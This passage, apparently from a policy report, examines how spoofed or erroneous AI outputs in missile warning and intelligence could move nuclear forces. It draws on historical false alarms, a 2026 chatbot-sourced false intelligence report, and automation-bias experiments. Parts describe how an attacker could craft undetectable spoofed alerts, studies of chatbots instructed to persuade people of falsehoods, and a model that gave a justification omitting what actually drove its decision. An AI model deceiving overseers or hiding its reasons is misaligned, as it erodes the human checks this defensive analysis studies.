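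| Classifying | False Track Reduction, as Stengel describes it | Each track with a mark or score | No tracks, but perhaps the measurements behind the score |
| Fusing sensors | Pathfinder; the planned Synthesis Engine | One combined picture | Disagreements between sensors, and reports that the software merged or rejected |
| Summarising intelligence | Language software for messages and reports | A short text or a warning indicator | Original wording, caveats, and reports that the software judged irrelevant |
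| Recommending action | The data recommender of Ray and colleagues | A suggested next step | Options that the software ranked lower or never considered |

The evidence is weakest for the last two forms. Mishra and Reiner write that language tools "could be and often are applied" to diplomatic messages and intelligence reports in nuclear command systems, but they do not name a system that does this. The recommender in the table only points an analyst towards data and does not advise on how a country should respond to an attack. Mishra and Reiner expect that in the coming years military software will generate and compare several courses of action within seconds. The public descriptions of FORGE, Pathfinder and False Track Reduction include no such function.

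An officer may depend on several of these forms in sequence. Detection software forms the tracks, a filter removes some of them, a classifier labels the rest, and a fusion tool combines them with other reports. Even if the officer's display labels everything it receives and hides nothing, the officer sees only what the earlier steps let through.

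## What a false alert does before anyone decides to launch

A warning crew has only a few minutes to judge an alert, and parts of the armed forces start to move before the crew has finished. A spoofed alert can therefore have consequences even if every reviewer correctly judges it false. How serious those consequences are depends on how long each reviewer takes and what the forces have standing orders to do in the meantime.

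### The time budget

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. During the Cold War, American infrared satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of such a launch, while the older radars gave about 15, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress on China's armed forces estimates that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes.

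The crew then has to say whether the report is credible. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, put the deadline for a first assessment at about three minutes. The president has three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a passage the Archive quotes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon.

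Together, these figures put the crew's first verdict six or seven minutes after launch, though the sum is rough because it mixes countries and decades. That leaves twenty-odd minutes for the conferences, the president's briefing, the decision, the transmission of an order and the launch of any land-based missiles, which must leave their silos before the incoming warheads land. A missile launched from a submarine allows far less time. In the 1960s, the American radars that watched for submarine launches close to the coast gave three to seven minutes' warning, so the president's decision alone could have used up all of it.

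### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The best public record of what happens in the minutes after a false alert comes from June 1980, when a faulty chip put 2s into NORAD's messages. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter a few days later in a secret memo, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. No other command centre had a warning on its screens. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen began showing 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until the twelfth minute, when it displayed 200, and the senior duty officer there called a missile display conference. The count then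 changed to 220 missiles, all supposedly landed already.

The participants raised the call to a threat assessment conference and asked NORAD for its judgement. Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. NORAD answered that there was no attack, because nothing from the radars and satellites could account for the displays. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

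Brown told Carter that the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start, because their boards also showed sensor readings and those were blank. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. SAC took these first steps even when it knew the data was ambiguous, so that the bombers would survive if the warning was true. The containment claim relies on the officers' doubt, but that doubt had no effect on the forces' first response.

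According to Brown's memo, Pacific Command launched its aircraft because a threat assessment conference was in session, though the National Security Archive calls the reasons for the launch mysterious. The conference was meant to find out whether the alert was real. The review itself therefore prompted the launch, without anyone having to believe that missiles were coming.

The error happened again three days later. Engineers had changed the program to recognise a repeat, but the change failed to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, attributed the system's wider shortcomings to poor management and to an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job.

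All of these steps could be reversed. No bomber taxied or took off in June 1980, and Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would keep it that way. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, which also counts in favour of the safeguards. American bombers came off daily alert in 1991, so the first steps after a false alert would be different today, though a president could order the bombers back on alert in a crisis.

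### The alarm that looked right

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss. NORAD tested its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live warning display. Pentagon briefings at the time blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the display as having the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The warning appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault.

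NORAD sent up ten fighters. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary on board. Kimball (2019) adds that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to a later account by the National Security Archive, NORAD took eight minutes to reach its conclusion about a display of 1,400 missiles, which suggests that Blair's three minutes is a target crews can miss. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, which exposed the error.

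In Gates's account of one alarm from this period, a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, Odom rang a third time to say the other warning systems had reported no launches.

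The Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely because Odom is on record as having listened to the Pentagon's conference call that night, and because a count of 2,200 looks like the output of a chip that was turning zeros into 2s, although 250 does not. In the autumn of 1979, Odom had objected to a new option for launching missiles while under attack. Odom wrote in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019) that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify it.

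Two later alarms occurred on Moscow's side. Stanislav Petrov dismissed one on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and that protocol required a decision based on the computer's readings. He instead reported a malfunction, swayed by the small number of missiles detected and by radar operators who had seen nothing. His report kept the alert from being passed up the chain of command as an attack, and there is no public sign that any forces moved.

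On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Its early flight resembled a missile launch from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that the nuclear briefcase had been in use for the first time. Continued tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how seriously the Russian command took the alarm.

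### Clues an attacker would leave out

An attacker who had read these accounts could avoid producing most of the evidence that exposed the errors. The size of the apparent attack exposed the error in 1983, and the flight path did so in 1995, but an attacker could choose both. The numbers didn't match in June 1980 because the bad chip was in a device that prepared messages for command centres other than NORAD. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed a false missile. Manipulating an earlier stage, such as the software that turns sensor data into tracks, would put the same figures on every screen.

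Brown's repairs were aimed at faults, and they do less against deliberate deception. NORAD switched to a backup computer that sent identical information to all the command centres, which removed the disagreement between them but would also spread an upstream deception to every centre. Voice circuits that stayed open all the time let the crews compare their screens, but comparing them exposes an error only if the screens differ. The change that failed on 6 June was meant to recognise an error that engineers had already seen, whereas an attacker would look for one they had not.

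The 1979 display is probably the closest recorded case to a deliberate deception, because the people who wrote the exercise wanted it to look like a Soviet attack. Officers at all four command centers saw the same believable picture, and only the sensors, which showed no missiles, contradicted it. A modern officer might not have that clue if the attacker has manipulated what the sensor receives, or if the officer can see the sensor data only through software the attacker has fooled. Much then depends on whether a radar can check the report in time.

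An attacker cannot make a spoofed missile land, or fake the troop movements and political dispute that usually come before a war. In a crisis, however, the dispute already exists, and the troop movements may too.

### Two actions by one operator

Theatre crews have even less time. The 2011 instruction requires an operator to act twice to send a report, though a site commander may relax this rule in a crisis or war. The same operator performs both actions, so this is not the two-person rule used for nuclear weapons, as Hayes points out.

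The second press only prevents an accidental press, so waiving it removes little protection against a spoofed alert. But the exception shows that commanders tend to remove steps when they expect missiles, and those are the conditions an attacker would choose.

Once a theatre report is released, little slows it down. The first site to detect a launch immediately opens a voice conference. The Missile Warning Center, whose job is to determine whether the event is real, hears the report at the same time as the forces in the field. It then gives them a worst case and identifies anything it knows to be false. Some sites can also feed warnings directly into the data links that military units use to share tactical information.

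A site that discovers its report was false must immediately send a cancellation message and announce the cancellation on the voice conference. Some listeners may have left by then, since the instruction allows participants to leave for more urgent tasks. Under the same instruction, crews should expect no answer from some users, "particularly during real world events." A spoken retraction could therefore reach fewer people than the alarm did, though the data message should still get through.

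A false alert does slight harm if it only makes soldiers take cover, and more if it makes a battery fire scarce interceptors at nothing. According to the instruction, the type of missile named in a report also prompts actions at the operational and strategic levels, so a theatre error can have effects well outside the theatre. Hayes thinks this danger has grown. In the 1980s, specialists took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which they expected to dampen a regional error. Hayes's impression is that the present system is globally centralised and could amplify such an error within minutes.

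### What the other side sees

Protective steps can look like preparations for an attack. Engines start, command aircraft take off and radio traffic increases, and foreign intelligence services watch for all of these signs. If a spoofed alert leads one country to take these steps, its rival's warning officers will see real aircraft movements, reported by working sensors and software that nobody has manipulated. Checking their own equipment would therefore not reveal that the sequence began with a deception somewhere else.

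There is no proof that this happened in 1979 or 1980. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not known of the warning at the time. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the American alert as it happened or Moscow learned of it from the newspapers. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would say only that they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

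Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argues that luck and timing helped. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if relations had been at breaking point, American commanders might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. Brown's confidence in human safeguards came from alarms whose timing was accidental, but a deliberate attacker would choose when to trigger one.

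### How much an alert should count

Timing matters so much because the meaning of an alert depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alert, *d* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises an alert when there is no attack, then the chance that an alert is genuine is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the chance that an attack occurs and triggers an alert. The denominator adds the chance of an alert without an attack. The inputs below are illustrative because the real values are secret or unknown. In this example, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and every probability covers the same short period, such as one watch.

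| Situation | Chance of attack before the alert | False-alert rate | Chance that the alert is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, no spoofing | 1 percent | 0.1 percent | about 91 percent |
| Crisis, with spoofing | 1 percent | 10 percent | about 9 percent |
| Calm, no spoofing | one in a million | 0.1 percent | about 0.1 percent |
| Calm, with spoofing | one in a million | 10 percent | about 0.001 percent |

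In the first row's scenario, 100,000 watches during crises of this kind would include 1,000 with an attack, and the system would detect 990 of those attacks. It would also raise 99 false alerts in the other 99,000 watches, so 990 of the 1,089 alerts, or 91 percent, would be genuine. Spoofing would raise the number of false alerts to 9,900, ten times the 990 genuine ones.

In calm times a spoofed alert should not help an attacker. Even an officer who doesn't suspect spoofing should put the odds at about a thousand to one against a real attack, and American crews in effect reason this way when they dismiss most of what they see. At the normal error rate, an alert is more likely true than false only if the chance of an attack was above roughly one in a thousand before it arrived. A serious crisis might well raise the chance above that level, and the same signal from the same equipment would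 then probably be real.

The attacker exploits the gap between the first two rows. An officer who relies on the system's peacetime record will read the alert as 91 percent likely to be genuine when the correct figure is 9 percent. This mistake is easy to make with learned software because testers measure its false-alert rate on ordinary data, with nobody trying to raise it. An officer could correct for this only by estimating how likely a deception is, and a crisis that makes a real attack more likely also makes a deception more likely. Two competent officers looking at the same screen could justify very different estimates of whether the alert is genuine.

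Even if officers assessed the alert correctly, some forces would still move. A 9 percent chance of losing the bomber force is enough to justify starting the engines, and so is a much smaller one. Protective steps sacrifice little compared with what they protect, so commanders sensibly take them on weak evidence. An attacker who wants only to trigger those steps needs an alert that is hard to rule out in two minutes, which is much easier to produce than one a president would believe. Experiments can test how often officers follow wrong advice from a machine, but in June 1980 the crews moved while the officers already doubted the display.

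### Why anyone would provoke a nuclear state

A government that persuades its enemy that missiles are on the way invites a real launch in return, most obviously at its own cities. This is a strong argument against spoofing an all-out attack, particularly for a nuclear power that expects to be the target of the retaliation. It may be the main reason to think such an attempt is unlikely.

It is weaker in other cases. A third party that thought it could hide its role might hope to set two rivals against each other while staying out of range. A country fighting a conventional war might spoof short-range missiles only to make its opponent waste interceptors. If the opponent were the United States, this could still affect nuclear forces, because American theatre and strategic warning use the same satellites and ground station. An intelligence service might want to watch how the other side goes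 on alert, and wrongly judge that it could keep the alert from going further.

A patient attacker might also want crews to disbelieve real alerts. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause "a real alarm to be ignored." Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, had complained months before that false alerts were not rare and that people handled them complacently. Even if crews caught every spoofed alert, they could still learn to discount the next one. They would have reason to, because if they believed that one watch in ten brought a false alert, a genuine alert in a crisis would look only 9 percent likely to be true.

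Given these motives, the reply depends on the attacker both wanting to avoid a nuclear response and judging correctly what will cause one. No public evidence suggests that any state has tried to spoof a nuclear warning system.

### The Chinese ship

No machine learning was involved in the four Cold War and post-Cold War alarms. In a more recent case, outside nuclear warning, advice from an AI system moved forces. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, revealed that the report was false. This was an error, and nothing in the published accounts points to an attack.

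The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* recounts the incident as four anonymous sources described it to CNN. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders received a report that looked like any other and began preparing to intercept the ship.

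Military planes were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board a ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN's article at length, identifies the report's author as an analyst in special operations command. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim may be exaggerated, since a boarding need not lead to war, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also relays that American forces came close to boarding.

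The chatbot was strictly advisory. It could not publish a report or move an aircraft, and an analyst reviewed its answer before anyone else saw it. The analyst missed the error, and the review made it harder to spot because the commanders saw a colleague's assessment instead of a chatbot's answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from (*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, 2026). Schneider said AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source.

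Supporters of the containment claim can fairly point out that a later review caught the error. Officials stopped the operation before anyone boarded the ship, and it continued its voyage. But the forces had already moved, and a Chinese crew or satellite could have seen them. Keating notes that CNN did not explain exactly how the error was found, so it is hard to tell whether a routine check worked or somebody happened to ask the right question. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before and that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. The officials who caught this error also had far longer than the few minutes a warning crew has to judge a missile, because they were dealing with a cargo ship.

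## How often people follow wrong machine advice

The analyst who reported nuclear cargo on the Chinese ship made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. One case cannot show how common such errors are, but researchers can deliberately give many people wrong advice and count how many follow it. The subjects of the experiments described here were students, military cadets, pathologists and members of the public, not serving missile warning crews, so the exact rates may not hold for trained officers. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between people who have and have not seen the software fail, probably apply to them better.

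### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to the warning problem was part of an undergraduate thesis. In it, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 early warning indicators, some reassuring and some alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. They had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first.

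Two of the three groups also read a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but the student controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group's adviser was roughly right all four times, while the other's once reported an unreasonably high risk in a calm situation. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the adviser put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

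Of the people whose adviser had always been right, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no adviser and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the adviser fail once. The adviser's assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that participants saw, so they could check it. Many still followed it, which suggests that showing a reviewer contrary evidence is not enough to prevent this.

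The sample was small. The percentages and the total are consistent with groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11, 3 and 4 launches. On those counts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the trusted adviser's effect is an increase in the launch rate of about 5 to 41 percentage points. About 68 percent of participants said they had no relevant expertise, and only 9 percent had a military affiliation. The study also used only one crisis scenario, so its wording may have affected the result.

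The survey did not include a group that received the same assessment from a human expert. People might have deferred to a trusted colleague just as often, in which case the problem is not specific to machines. Real decision-makers might take more care than survey participants, or might defer more after the software had worked well for years.

Some deference was reasonable, because an adviser that has been right four times out of four deserves some trust. But that record would also help an attacker, even one who had done nothing to create it.

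### Cadets and aircraft

A larger experiment with a simpler task found that people followed wrong advice less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The 702 had taken part in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reported.

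Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. They gave an answer, then usually saw a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change it. The researchers randomly made some recommendations wrong. They measured commission errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a visual guide.

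When the algorithm was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3 percent). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it.

The paper also gives lower rates, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could have made the error. Doubling them gives 7.8 and 18.0 percent, close to the predicted rates.

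Even the higher figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. A participant whose first answer was wrong could not switch to the algorithm's wrong answer, yet those rounds seem to count in the total. During practice, 77 percent of the cadets' answers were right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, the rate of switching to wrong advice among cadets who started out right would be about 11 percent. The public's rate would rise more, because only 52 percent of its practice answers were right.

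Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct machine advice. They report nearly the same rate for cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent), and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because they counted every case in which a participant received correct advice and did not switch, which seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

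The cadets' training, which includes courses on working with AI, may explain why they performed better, but the data do not establish this. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who made the errors. Cadets may also differ from other young people in motivation or because of how the academy selected them, and they took the test three years later.

Across all rounds, the cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as having extensive testing and training, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made almost no difference. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is good judgement unless an attacker has fooled the software.

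### Why the rates differ

The gap between the 31.4 percent in the crisis simulation and the 8.3 percent among cadets is larger than the difference between the underlying effects. About 9 percent of people in the simulation launched with no adviser, so the trusted adviser accounts for roughly 23 percentage points. That is not far from the 18.2 percent for the public in the aircraft task, especially given the small groups in the simulation.

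The remaining gap has several plausible causes. A person can check a tail shape against a picture, but weighing 25 indicators of an enemy's intentions takes judgement. Participants in the simulation had also watched their adviser succeed four times, whereas the cadets had only read about how theirs was tested. The cadets had also committed to an answer before seeing any advice.

Expertise and familiarity with the task probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on explainable AI, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. Many of the nine tested paid online workers, who had little reason to review the advice carefully.

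Warning officers resemble the expert when they dismiss harmless events, which they do every day. They are more like the layperson when judging a real nuclear attack, because they have no experience of doing so, and the evidence might look more like the 25 indicators than like an aircraft's tail.

A rate of 8.3 percent is less reassuring if the attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting past an officer, eight attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Two officers who judged independently would both make the error less than 1 percent of the time, but a second officer helps less if both read the same manipulated output.

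### Less time

Evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a machine under time pressure. Theory suggests they do, because checking its advice takes effort they cannot spare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it.

One experiment tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with advice from an AI system. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

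Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent. Nineteen of these occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure had no visible effect on how often people made this error, though 38 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. The 560 cases include some in which the advice was right, as do the totals behind the smaller percentages for the cadets, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher than 7 percent.

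Time pressure did move the experts' estimates further toward the advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. When experts followed wrong advice across the threshold, their estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. In missile warning, time pressure might similarly worsen officers' estimates of how many missiles are coming, even if it did not make them accept false launches more often.

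The AI also reduced the experts' average error, both with and without the countdown, so a hospital might reasonably use it despite the 7 percent. But the software's mistakes arose naturally, and a better average would not protect against a mistake that an attacker had chosen.

Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey provides weaker evidence. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to an algorithm's answer in the harder rounds, when they had less time and the aircraft was more obscured. Either change could explain the result. The measure also includes switches to correct answers, and switching may be a good response to a difficult image.

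All these time limits are shorter than the roughly three minutes a warning crew has for its first assessment. But the crew has much more to do in that time, so it is hard to say which situation puts more pressure on the reviewer.

### Advice meant to mislead

In the cadet and pathology experiments, the advice was wrong by chance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a deliberate attack in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They instructed a chatbot to argue for false answers as persuasively as it could. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them.

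The most relevant version, with 420 students, tested whether a chatbot could overturn correct answers that students held with an average confidence of 95 percent. The chatbot was right on all of the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others, and it was wrong on the fifth for everyone. Some students talked with it for up to five minutes, while others saw only its answer in a one-line hint. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many adopted the false answer on the fifth.

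| Form of advice | Did students learn the correct answers? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | Yes | 25 percent | 6 percent |
| Conversation | Yes | 67 percent | 21 percent |
| One-line hint | No | 19 percent | 16 percent |
| Conversation | No | 38 percent | 48 percent |

With feedback, the one-line hint produced much the same pattern as the crisis simulation. People were more likely to follow a false answer after a good record and less likely after a bad one. Each of the eight groups had 39 to 61 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the pattern has now appeared in two quite different tasks.

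Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to whether students accepted its advice. Students who had received four false answers in a row were still willing to accept a fifth, because they did not know the earlier ones were false. Warning crews get feedback on ordinary alerts, because they soon learn that no missile has arrived. But an analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise intelligence may never learn whether the summary was right, and so may keep relying on the chatbot even if it has been compromised.

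Conversation was much more persuasive than a one-line hint. The hint is the better comparison for most existing warning tools, because software that filters or labels missile tracks does not hold conversations with officers. The higher rates from conversation are more relevant to language software of the kind involved in the Chinese ship incident. In another of the experiments, where participants had feedback, chatbots persuaded people in 83 percent of conversations and human advisers in 65 percent, counting both true and false answers.

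People were also poor at recognising deception. In the first experiment, students rated the likelihood that a consistently wrong chatbot had made honest mistakes at an average of 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. An officer might similarly reject a false alert and report a technical fault without suspecting an attack. This would contain that alert, but it could leave the attacker free to try again.

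The questions were low-stakes, and the students had no duty to get them right. The experiment also gave the deceptive adviser a fixed record, whereas a real attacker could choose when to deceive. *Position* (2025) explores attacks timed to a user's changing trust, but it uses simulated users, so it doesn't show how often people would fall for them.

### Two shootdowns

Military personnel have both followed wrong machine advice and rejected correct advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system was acting as an adviser. According to Kahn and colleagues, it had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

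The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are less clearly a case of bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and killed three people. They also blame an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The system therefore did more than advise, so the case is weaker evidence about strictly advisory software than about automation in general.

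An attacker could exploit either failure, so a remedy that simply makes officers more sceptical could reduce one danger and increase the other.

### Practice with staged failures

Letting people see the software fail has the largest measured effect of any remedy considered here. In the crisis simulation, seeing one failure cut the launch rate from 31.4 to 9.1 percent, about the same as with no adviser. Jones and colleagues tested conversations and hints, and found that a bad record had a similar effect when people received feedback, although their adviser failed four times.

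Practice in doubting the system may become more necessary as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Today's crews constantly see false tracks. A filter that removed most of these tracks would also remove much of the officers' daily practice in doubting the system.

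People who become warier of machine advice may also reject good advice. The crisis simulation did not measure this, but an experiment by Jones and colleagues gives a rough estimate. Chatbots that had answered either all four earlier questions correctly or only two of the four argued for a true or a false answer that the student doubted. Students accepted 96 percent of false answers from chatbots with a perfect record and 71 percent from those with a mixed record. The published totals imply that acceptance of true answers was also lower with a mixed record, at about 87 percent compared with 94 percent. Each group had only 16 to 24 people, so the size of this decrease is very uncertain, but it seems smaller than the decrease for false answers.

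A loss of seven percentage points could still matter if the correct advice were a warning of a real attack. The delay while the crew checks with a radar site may be harmless in peacetime, but it could use up most of the warning time during an attack from submarines.

The lesson may also transfer only partly to real warning crews. The staged failure in the simulation closely resembled the later test, because the adviser exaggerated the danger both times. An attacker would look for a failure that crews had not practised. Participants also took the test minutes after the staged failure, while an officer might face a real deception months after the last exercise. Exercises would need to be frequent and varied, and to include correct alerts that look suspicious, or officers might learn only to reject alerts.

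General education about AI is a less certain remedy. In the nine-country survey, the predicted chance of switching to an algorithm's answer was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction might increase confidence in the software before it improves judgement. However, the survey did not follow anyone through a course, so it does not show that a little teaching makes people's judgement worse.

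### Judging before seeing the advice

Officers who form their own view before seeing a machine's answer should be less influenced by it. The cadets worked this way, and the screen reminded them of their first answer before they made a final choice. Their error rate was fairly low, but Kahn and colleagues did not test a group that saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order helped. Under the same procedure, the public still followed wrong advice 18.2 percent of the time.

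The procedure is also awkward in missile warning, where an officer often looks at an event only because the software issued an alert. A second officer could examine the measurements without seeing the software's label, though this would require another trained person and use some of the available minutes. It would help if an attacker had manipulated the label, but not if the attacker had changed the measurements themselves.

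A simpler step is to make alerts as easy to dispute as to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If an officer can accept an alert with one button but must fill in a form to dispute it, the design helps the attacker. Making both choices equally easy would remove that advantage, though it would not give the officer any new evidence.

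### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are a popular answer to automation bias because they should let the reviewer spot bad reasoning, and to some extent they do. On the earlier questions in the experiment with 420 students, the chatbot persuaded 81 percent of the students who disagreed with it and received no feedback when it argued for the truth, and 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. One-line hints showed no such advantage for the truth. Students usually had strong opinions on these questions, so they may have known enough to notice a weak argument.

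But explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. On the final question, where the advice was always false, 42 percent of students accepted it after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a bare hint. The pathologists also had explanations on their screens, including images of the cells the software had detected. Wrong advice still overturned correct judgements in 7 percent of cases, but there was no comparison group, so whether the explanations helped or hurt is unknown.

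Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied what happens when an attacker controls the explanation for an AI system's answer. They showed 205 people correct and wrong answers, each with a written justification. When participants said they were relying on the explanation, their trust averaged 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who relied on their own knowledge distinguished the two much better, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

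The experiment measured how much people said they trusted answers, not what they decided, so it gives no rate of commission errors. It also had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, which would have shown how much trust the explanations added. It did show that a reader without relevant knowledge can find a false explanation about as trustworthy as a true one. The explanations that most increased trust in wrong answers resembled ordinary expert writing, so officers could not rely on an odd tone to detect deception.

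An attacker who controls the software's output may also control its explanation, depending on the point of attack. An attacker inside the software that writes the explanations could change the words directly. One who manipulates only the sensor input has less control, but the software would still base its explanation on false data. The explanation might describe the software's reasoning accurately and still support the false conclusion that a missile had been launched.

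Software can give misleading reasons for its decisions even when nobody has interfered with it, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what caused a decision. The student behind the crisis simulation also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same scenarios. GPT-3.5 never launched in the fifth crisis when it had no adviser, but it launched in nine of ten runs when it had one that had always been right. In five of those nine runs, it justified the launch without mentioning the adviser. Newer models may do better.

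An attacker could manipulate confidence scores in a similar way. None of these experiments tested a separate confidence score for each output. The closest evidence is that people relied more on advisers that were described more favorably. For algorithms in the nine-country survey, the increase was about 1.7 percentage points. A falsely high score might also increase reliance.

An explanation is more useful when it gives the officer something to check, such as a claim that only one satellite has detected the launch. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged users to verify the advice independently. An attacker could falsify such details too, but an officer with a direct line to a radar site might discover the deception.

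## Whether officers can see an alert that was suppressed

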